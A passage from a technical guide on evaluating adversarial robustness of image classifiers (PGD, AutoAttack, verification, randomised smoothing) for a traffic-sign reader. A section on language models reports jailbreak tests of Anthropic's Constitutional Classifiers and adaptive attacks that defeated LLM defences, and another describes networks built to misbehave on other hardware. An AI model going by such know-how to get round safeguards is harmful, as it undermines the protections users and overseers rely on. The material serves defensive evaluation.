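$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on that change. In tests on small photographs, ε is usually 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white.

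The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from a random permitted alteration and repeats one step:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The *gradient* ∇L gives the direction in which each pixel value has to change to increase the loss. The search moves every value by a small amount α in that direction. The *projection* P then pulls back any value that has gone beyond the limit. (Because this search increases the loss, "ascent" would be the more accurate name.)

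For example, if the limit is 8, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 may vary between 92 and 108. If the search starts it at 103 and raises it by 2 per step, it reaches 107 after two steps. The third step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. The search updates all the pixel values at once in this way and calculates a new gradient after each step. These new gradients are the advantage over the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which relies on the first gradient all the way to the limit.

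For stickers, the tester changes the projection so that only pixels inside the sticker can vary, and only to printable colours. The tester must also average the loss over many distances and angles, because a sticker that works from only one exact distance poses little threat.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

When a search finds a harmful alteration, anyone can check it by running the network on the altered picture. When it finds none, it may have missed one, so a test can only overstate robust accuracy. Testing 10,000 signs instead of 1,000 doesn't solve this problem. It gives the provider a more precise figure for how often *this search* fails, but that figure may be far above the true robust accuracy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe an unequal burden of proof, in which a defender has to show that no attack method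 works while an attacker needs only one that does.

Combining several searches helps, as long as the tester counts a picture as failed when any of the searches finds an error on it. Suppose one search finds errors on 300 of 1,000 signs, and another finds errors on 280, including 100 that the first one missed. Separately, they give robust accuracies of 70% and 72%. Together, they find errors on 400 signs, so the true value is at most 60%.

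Even established searches miss many errors. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows six photographs on which two earlier searches found no error when they could change 50 of the 50,176 pixels, while the paper's new search found an error on all six. These photographs were presumably chosen to show off the new method, but a test with only the older searches would have counted all six as robust.

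Sometimes PGD fails because of rounding. Suppose the sign reader gives "80" a score 200 points above the limit with the next-highest score. When the software converts the scores to probabilities, that second limit gets about 10 to the power −87, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. If the tester divides all scores by 100, the network still gives the same answers, but the lead shrinks to 2 points, "80" gets a probability of about 88%, and the search works again. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this effect in a published network, whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value until the scores were rescaled.

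### Defences that failed when others tested them

A failed search for harmful alterations can be misleading, as a long series of broken defences has shown. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose inventors claimed that they withstood fully informed attackers. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which means they made the gradient useless for the search, for example by randomly changing the picture, but harmful alterations still existed. By adapting the search to each defence, the researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partially. The accuracy of the six fell to 9% or less on the test pictures.

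*Adversarial training* was one of the two defenses that didn't rely on this effect. The developer runs PGD during training to alter the pictures and teaches the network the right answers for them. This defense kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and most of today's leading networks use some version of it.

The obvious remedy was for inventors to test their own defences with *adaptive attacks*, designed with full knowledge of the defence. By 2020, nearly all of them did. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they examined. Many inventors had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

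One of the thirteen, *k-winners-take-all*, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the loss jump when a picture changes even slightly, so the gradient at one point is no guide to nearby points. The inventors reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 for a network that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adding the defence to adversarial training had made the network less robust.

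Croce and Hein wanted a test that didn't depend on the tester's skill or honesty. Their *AutoAttack* runs four different searches with fixed settings and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest harmful change, and the fourth tries random changes without using the gradient. They ran it on 49 published networks. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and in 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Some of their results on CIFAR-10 show why one search is not enough:

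| Network | PGD version, usual loss | PGD version, new loss | Smallest harmful change | Without gradient | All four combined | Reported by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 (adversarial training) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
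| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 (k-winners-take-all) | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

A tester who used only the first search would have called the last network the most robust of the five, although it had no robustness. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, as the k-winners-take-all row shows. AutoAttack reduced accuracy only to 18.5%, while the adaptive attack on a network with the same defence reduced it to 0.16%.

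Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, argues that a standard test is mostly accurate if the ranking restricts the kinds of network it accepts. Both can be right, because AutoAttack works well for networks with ordinary adversarial training and much less well for the unusual designs that need an adaptive attack. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test.

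Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a new defence and reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The first version of their paper contained incorrect results because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. An attack that stays within the limit can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it. An attack that exceeds the limit can understate it, so an evaluator should also check that the altered pictures stay within the permitted change.

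### Warning signs of a weak test

An evaluator can often detect a weak search from the provider's own results. Athalye and colleagues, and later Carlini and colleagues, list results that should not occur if the search works properly.

| Result | Why it is suspicious | What it probably reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy doesn't fall when the permitted change grows | Larger limits allow every smaller change too | The search gets stuck or has a bug |
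| Accuracy stays above zero with unlimited changes | The attacker could replace the whole picture | The search is not working |
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | Many steps should find at least as much | The longer search gets stuck |
| A search without the gradient beats one with it | The second search has more information | The network hides its gradient |
| Random changes cause errors that the search missed | A targeted search should beat luck | The search needs improvement |
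| Twice as many steps find more errors | A finished search has nothing left to find | The tester stopped too early |

Suppose the provider tests the sign reader on speed-limit signs that read 30 and reports a robust accuracy of 78% for stickers on up to 5% of the sign, 79% for 10% and 78% for 20%. These figures can't all be close to the truth. Every 5% sticker is also allowed under the 10% limit, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the limit increases, and it would be strange if four times the area gave the attacker no advantage. With stickers on 100% of the sign, the attacker could paste a complete 80 over the 30, and accuracy would drop to zero.

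An auditor can sometimes use simple arithmetic to show that a reported score is impossible. If an attacker may change every brightness value by half the full range, they can turn any picture into the same plain grey. No network can do better than guessing on such pictures, so a higher score must come from a faulty test.

These signs appear in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballot papers, tested one network with no effective limit on the changes. Robust accuracy should then have been zero, but one of the standard searches left it at 16%. The researchers recognised the problem and refined a different search instead of reporting the network as partly robust.

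An evaluator can't use the list as a pass mark. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the best defences don't. A suspicious result is a good reason to reject a test. Clean results support the test only weakly, though the support is stronger if someone other than the provider has seriously tried to break the system.

### The best published scores

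RobustBench is the best place to find out how robust networks can be to attacks. It tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and replaces a score if someone finds a stronger attack, so it lists the best *known* robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared RobustBench's 186 networks with ordinary ones that had no protection against attacks.

| Test pictures and limit | Networks | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, without attack |
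|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The leader | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Average of 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Average of 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

After more than a decade of research, even the leading network thus fails under attack on about a quarter of tiny photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, it is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Such gaps are partly due to differences in architecture. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy without an attack is on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary network, but 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

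For the sign reader, even a much smaller loss would be serious, because one percentage point of accuracy means ten million more misread signs a year across the fleet. A provider that accepts such a loss to protect against a few stickers could easily make the roads more dangerous, so it should report both accuracies side by side and use the failure analysis to weigh them.

A ranking should also include its date, because the leading network can change. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, but in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, the leader was a network with *MeanSparse*, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. To save computing time, the June paper ran fewer searches on a quarter of the test pictures, and its scores were about 0.5 points higher than the official ones.

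*MeanSparse* (2024) includes an adaptive attack on a small network, ResNet-18. The attack lowered accuracy further than ordinary PGD but left much of the improvement intact. An evaluator would want to see the same attack on the large network that holds the record.

The choice of attack can change how networks rank. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured one network at 48.4% with PGD and another at 46.0%. With AutoAttack, the first fell to 42.4% and the second to 43.1%. That last difference is only seven photographs, too few to show that the second network is more robust, but a buyer who relied on PGD would have seen a clear lead for the first.

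### Would larger networks solve the problem?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted a formula to their loss under attack. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

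Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but *E* stays the same. According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off at around 90%.

Their best network reached 74% after training on 300 million artificial pictures, which took more than 10²¹ calculations. They estimate that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This forecast extrapolates by a factor of a billion, so it is too uncertain to take literally, and a better training method could change it completely. It is still good evidence that a provider can't solve the problem just by buying more computing power.

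The researchers also showed altered pictures to people, who labelled only around 90% of them correctly. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A network that calls such a picture a deer instead of a horse may be right, yet the test counts it as an error. Robust accuracy can therefore understate how sensibly a network behaves, even though the search overstates robust accuracy itself. The human study was small, but it gives the sign reader's provider good reason to have people check that they can still read the altered signs before it counts any errors.

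### What the score leaves out

A robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 measures robustness to attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than that and leaves the rest unchanged. But it has to work from many distances and in different light, whereas the attacker in the standard test can set every pixel exactly. The score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for robustness to stickers, and the provider has to test stickers separately, first in software and then with printed stickers on real signs.

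The per-pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. BSI points out that people may find small changes to individual pixels more obvious than a slight transformation of the whole picture. If the camera shifts by one pixel, values along the edge of every digit can change by much more than 8/255, but nobody will see a difference.

Training against one type of alteration often gives little protection against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten networks when it took the worst result over several types of alteration. The ten networks don't include the current leaders, so the figure may not apply to them, but a provider should expect a substantial drop. Carlini and colleagues think that a network which fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, but passing that test doesn't show that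 a network will withstand realistic attacks.

RobustBench networks also perform a different task, which is to assign one label to one photograph. The sign reader has to find the sign in a street scene, follow it through a video and compare its answer with a map. Each step can stop an attack or give attackers a new target, so the provider should test the complete system as well as the network.

### Claims about language models

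Language models have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in image attacks, because an attacker can write anything. Someone also has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. Developers usually report the share of attacks that succeed, or how long skilled people tried without success.

In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic published results from both human and automated attacks on its *Constitutional Classifiers*, additional models that check the inputs and outputs of its chatbot Claude. It had asked outside testers to find a "universal jailbreak", in this case a single approach that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic developed a more practical version and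 tested it with 10,000 automatically generated attacks. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no such protection.

Anthropic then opened a public test with eight questions in February 2025. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The claim about the 3,000 hours was still true, but it applied only to the prototype. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting the public to try and for publishing the result.

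The 4.4% is a success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of almost 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and many attackers would give up or attract attention. Even so, a low success rate per attempt gives little assurance when attempts take little effort.

Other defences for language models have failed in ways more like the earlier defences for image classifiers. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier re-evaluations, tested twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet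 is robust in practice, has provable guarantees and works for large models that process both text and images.

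## What a formal guarantee covers and where it stops

If a search for harmful stickers finds nothing, the provider can't be sure whether the sign reader is robust or the search was too weak. A *formal guarantee* removes this doubt because it is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, or holds with a stated probability. For one picture of a 30 sign, the set might be all versions in which no pixel value differs by more than 2/255, and the property might be that the network reads them all as a 30.

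Researchers mainly use two methods. *Verification* follows the network's arithmetic to bound every output it could produce for inputs in the set. *Randomised smoothing* runs the network on many noisy copies of a picture and derives a guarantee from how often the most common label appears.

### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest kind of verification replaces numbers with intervals. If a brightness of 100 may change by up to 2, the verifier feeds in the interval from 98 to 102 and calculates an interval that must contain each later value. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative one. Many networks then apply a *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so an interval from −3 to 5 becomes 0 to 5. At the end, the verifier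 has an interval for the difference between the right answer's score and each wrong answer's score. If all these intervals lie above zero, no permitted alteration can change the network's answer.

This method never misses a possible output, but it may include impossible ones. Suppose the lead depends on a single input *x* between −1 and 1:

$$\text{lead} = 0.4 + \operatorname{relu}(x) - \operatorname{relu}(x)$$

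The two ReLU terms always cancel, so the lead is always 0.4. Interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated values between 0 and 1, so it allows their difference to be anything from −1 to 1 and the lead to fall to −0.6. The verifier therefore can't prove that the lead is positive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that for complicated functions this *dependency problem* can make the intervals far too wide. In a deep network, the errors also accumulate, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

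Modern verifiers reduce the problem by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) lies between *x*/2 and (*x* + 1)/2. The difference between the two ReLU terms is then at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 0.5. The lines give a tighter bound than the intervals because they account for both terms depending on the same input.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer here, which is 0. If *x* is negative or zero, both terms are 0. If *x* is positive, both terms equal *x*, so they cancel.

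| Method | Difference between the two ReLU terms | Lowest possible lead | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | −0.6 | No |
| Straight lines | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.1 | No |
| Straight lines and two cases | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |

*Branch and bound* automates this. The verifier calculates limits for the lead and, if they are too loose, splits one ReLU into its two cases and recalculates the limits for each. It stops when it has a proof for every case or finds an alteration that changes the answer.

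### Why exact verification can take too long

Every ReLU that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases to check, so a network with *n* of them may have 2 to the power *n* cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, a verifier can often skip nearly all of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, reports that after the verifier had split about 10% of the ReLUs into cases, often only one case was possible for each of the rest.

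They also show that no such luck is guaranteed, because verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Problems of this kind have solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. Verification belongs to this group because ReLUs can represent logic. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each either 0 or 1, the expression

$$1 - \operatorname{relu}(1 - a - b - c)$$

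equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it means "*a* or *b* or *c*". By combining such expressions, one can turn a large logic puzzle into a network that produces a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast and exact for every network could then solve every such puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular sign reader might be much easier to verify. But a provider can't know in advance how long a proof will take, so practical verifiers have a time limit and may stop without an answer. A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove everything that is true. Interval arithmetic on its own is sound but not complete.

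### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. In each task, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 tasks (94%), but 1,182 of its answers were counterexamples. The share of solved tasks therefore measures the tool's performance rather than the networks' robustness.

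| Networks | Weights | Input values | Tasks | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
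| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. The largest network in the table has 138 million weights, and the winner solved all 18 tasks for it, but some of those tasks allow only a single pixel to change. For the much smaller vision transformers, 77 tasks remained unsolved, partly because their arithmetic is more complicated than sums and ReLUs. The shares of tasks solved also don't apply to ordinary pictures, because the organisers of several task sets left out pictures that a simple method could already verify.

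The traffic sign tasks are the closest to the sign reader. They use three networks whose weights are almost all either +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy. For each network, the researchers chose three pictures and five limits on how much each pixel value could change. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 tasks. This design is unusual, so other sign networks may do better, but a carmaker can't count on a good verifier to produce a proof.

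Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved that 35.5% of the test pictures were both correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 8/255. It ran out of time on only 1.3%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. A provider who chooses such a network for its guarantee gives up a lot of accuracy. This one classified only 57.2% of undisturbed pictures correctly, compared with 93.6% for the leading network on RobustBench. The RobustBench network also classifies 75.3% correctly under attack, but a stronger attack could lower that figure.

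That certainty also depends on the verifier, a program that can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

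A false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other tasks. An evaluator should therefore ask for the same result from a second verifier, or for a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues want to require checkable proofs in the long term.

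### A guarantee from a vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the network's arithmetic altogether. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a bell curve to every pixel value in each copy, and lets the network classify them all. The most frequent answer wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no alteration smaller than the following radius can change the winner:

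$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. *p_A* is a lower limit for the winner's share of the vote and *p_B* an upper limit for the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

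Assuming the runner-up received all the other votes, *p_B* is 1 − *p_A*, and the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(*p_A*). With a noise level σ of 0.5 and a winner's share *p_A* of 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. Altering the picture shifts the centre of its cloud. If the shift is small compared with the noise, most of the new cloud lies where the old one was, so the vote can't change much. After an alteration of size *d*, the winner's share is at least

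$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the share starts at 99% and is still at least 91% at *d* = 0.5 and at least 63% at *d* = 1. The guarantee ends at *d* = 1.16, the smallest distance at which the share could fall to 50%.

The argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it also applies to networks far too large for a verifier. But the guarantee covers the vote, not the network on its own, so the provider has to install the whole voting procedure in the car rather than use it only in the laboratory.

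The guarantee is also only probabilistic, because nobody can calculate the exact shares. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. Getting an answer without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close.

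An attacker can cause such close votes with an alteration just inside the radius, which may leave the right answer with only slightly more than half the votes. The system may then refuse to answer, in which case the sign reader would report no speed limit rather than a wrong one.

Noise also lowers accuracy. In 2019, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of ImageNet photographs, and Cohen and colleagues could certify 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified share at 0.5 to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification, but a radius of 0.5 still covers only small alterations.

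### Why the radius does not cover a sticker

If an attacker spreads an alteration of size 1.16 evenly over all 150,528 values of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.003$$

or about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. A small sticker that changes 1% of the values by 0.5 each has a size of

$$\sqrt{1{,}505 \times 0.5^2} \approx 19.4$$

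This is almost 17 times the radius. A sticker that stayed within the radius could change only five values by 0.5, which is less than two full pixels.

Stronger noise can't close this gap. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certified radius is about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation. To cover the sticker, that standard deviation would have to be about 5, or five times the range from black to white, which would make the sign impossible to see. Cohen and colleagues point out that pictures with higher resolution stay recognisable under stronger noise. But the same sticker covers more pixels at higher resolution, so the radius needed to cover it grows too.

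A verifier can in principle handle stickers by letting every pixel under the sticker take any value. But a sticker of 22 by 22 pixels, which covers about 1% of the picture, can sit in 41,209 positions, and the proof has to cover all of them. The intervals for the covered pixels are also as wide as possible, which makes the bounds on the output much looser.

### One picture, one kind of change, one version

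Both methods normally give a guarantee only for inputs close to one particular input. A provider with proofs for 1,960 of 2,000 test pictures still has no proof for the next sign on the road. It can only estimate how often a proof would succeed for new signs, using the same statistics and the same kind of random sample as an ordinary test.

Even a flawless proof that the network's answer stays the same doesn't show that the answer is correct. On a test set, the provider can avoid this problem by counting only pictures that the network also classifies correctly. Pictures taken in traffic have no labels, so the problem would remain even if the car calculated a new guarantee for each one.

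Katz and colleagues tried to extend the guarantee to all inputs. They placed two copies of a network side by side, gave them slightly different inputs and asked the verifier to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount. This doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer restricts the inputs to a small region, and it succeeded only for small networks. Such a guarantee is impossible for the class the network finally chooses. If a picture of a 30 gradually changes into a picture of an 80, the network's answer has to switch at some point, and a tiny change there is enough to switch it.

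The set of alterations also needs an exact mathematical description. In one set of 100 competition tasks, which concerns movements of an indoor camera, α,β-CROWN solved 99, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The sign reader's provider could describe fog by the formula for lost contrast and try to prove robustness to that. The proof would hold for the formula, and the provider would still have to show that real fog behaves like it.

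A proof applies to one set of weights, so the provider needs a new proof after retraining the network or compressing it for a cheaper chip. The proof also doesn't cover the map check or the software that finds the sign in the street scene.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. An evaluator can use it to check how a provider carried out a proof, but following the standard doesn't extend the proof to more inputs.

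### When the car rounds differently

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but a real chip rounds after every step, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the chip can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. If the chip subtracts before adding 1, the result is 1. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between devices and even between runs.

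Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof of robustness. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a picture that a verifier had declared robust but on which the network, as actually computed, changed its answer after a permitted alteration. The rate for ordinary pictures is probably much lower, because they deliberately searched at the edge of what the verifier could prove. They warn that even proving robustness for a slightly larger alteration than the provider claims gives no guarantee.

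The problem is worse if someone has built the network to deceive. Szász and colleagues made networks that work normally in one computing environment and give wrong answers in another. Every verifier they tested missed the fault in at least one of these networks. A carmaker that trains its own sign reader faces little risk from this, but one that buys a finished network should not accept a supplier's proof for different hardware.

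*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools that check a network's program code instead of an idealised model. It gives the example of SoftSign, a function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers rounding in guarantees that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

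VNN-COMP also tightened its rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted ones slightly outside the permitted alterations, so two tools could both count as right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. A counterexample must now stay exactly within the limits. If the network's output misses the value needed to refute the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

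The most practical remedy is to make the deployed calculation predictable. Szász and colleagues say that interval methods remain sound if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that calculate only with multiples of a fixed step, which can eliminate rounding differences. In either case, the provider should name the chip, software and number format for which the proof holds.

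### Where proofs work well

In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues called formal verification of neural networks "at least extremely difficult". That description is still fair for a network that processes camera images, but much less so for a small network with a few meaningful inputs.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. An engineer can therefore describe a class of dangerous situations, such as "the other aircraft is close and directly ahead", with a few limits on these inputs, whereas nobody can describe all pictures of a 30 sign this way.

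Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proof covers every combination of inputs within the stated limits. An earlier certification effort had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out an error between two simulated cases. For another property, the verifier found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

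Verifying these networks has also become much faster. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed more than four and a half days of computing to prove one property for 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of under two minutes each.

Other tasks cover more than the network itself. In one set, the verifier receives a controller and equations for the system it controls. It has to show that the system obeys its safety constraints and can't leave the safe region, for every state within specified limits. These systems have only two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples. In a set on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 tasks, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples.

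The sign reader's provider could use this by dividing the system into parts, an option Berghoff and colleagues recommend considering at the planning stage. A large network would still read the sign, and the provider would have to test it. A much smaller network could set the car's speed, using only the current speed, the distance to the car in front and the reported limit. It is realistic to prove that this smaller network never accelerates the car beyond the reported limit. But if the large network reads a 30 sign as an 80, the car can pass the school at 80 km/h without violating the proven property.

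## Documenting the level achieved and its limits

Someone told only that the provider has proved the cruise control safe may not realise that the proof doesn't cover misread signs. A test result can mislead in the same way if nobody recorded the test conditions. The provider therefore needs a *robustness record*, a document that states how robust the system was found to be, how the provider measured this, and what the evidence doesn't cover.

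### What belongs in the record

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System version | Nobody can tell whether the result applies to the network in the car |
| Claim, with its target and confidence level | The provider can pick a target after seeing the result |
| Disturbances considered | Readers assume that the test covered whatever they have in mind |
| Disturbances excluded, with reasons | Nobody can tell a deliberate decision from an oversight |
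| Origin of the test data | The same signs may have been in the training data |
| Methods and settings | Nobody can repeat the test or notice that it was too weak |
| Results for each disturbance and level | A good average hides a bad condition |
| Unmet targets | The carmaker learns about them from its customers |
| Residual risk | The carmaker can't judge whether the car needs another safeguard |
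| Instructions for users | Drivers rely on the sign reader where its provider wouldn't |

Exclusions are easy to forget because people writing up a test tend to describe what they did. The reasons for the exclusions matter as much as the list. If the carmaker sells its cars only in Malta, it can ignore an exclusion for snow. If the car is supposed to detect snow-covered signs, the carmaker should ask for the detector's test results. If snow was excluded only because none fell during the test period, nobody knows how large the risk is.

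Documentation of the data's origin should include more than the name of a collection. Poretschkin and colleagues ask providers who take training and test data from the same source to discuss whether the test pictures vary enough to reveal overfitting. In their example, a network trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may fail on pictures rotated by 45 degrees, and a test that uses only 90-degree rotations would not reveal this.

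The documentation should describe methods and settings precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives an example in its guide to robustness, in which a system classifies reports as true or false and changing a few words should not alter the result. The testers select equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly change 5% of the words using a general Spanish word list, and check how the outputs vary. With the word list and the random seed, another laboratory could reproduce this test exactly. The agency also wants providers to explain in the documentation how to interpret the robustness figure. A driver or hospital manager may need that explanation more than the word list.

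### Recording requirements that are only partly met

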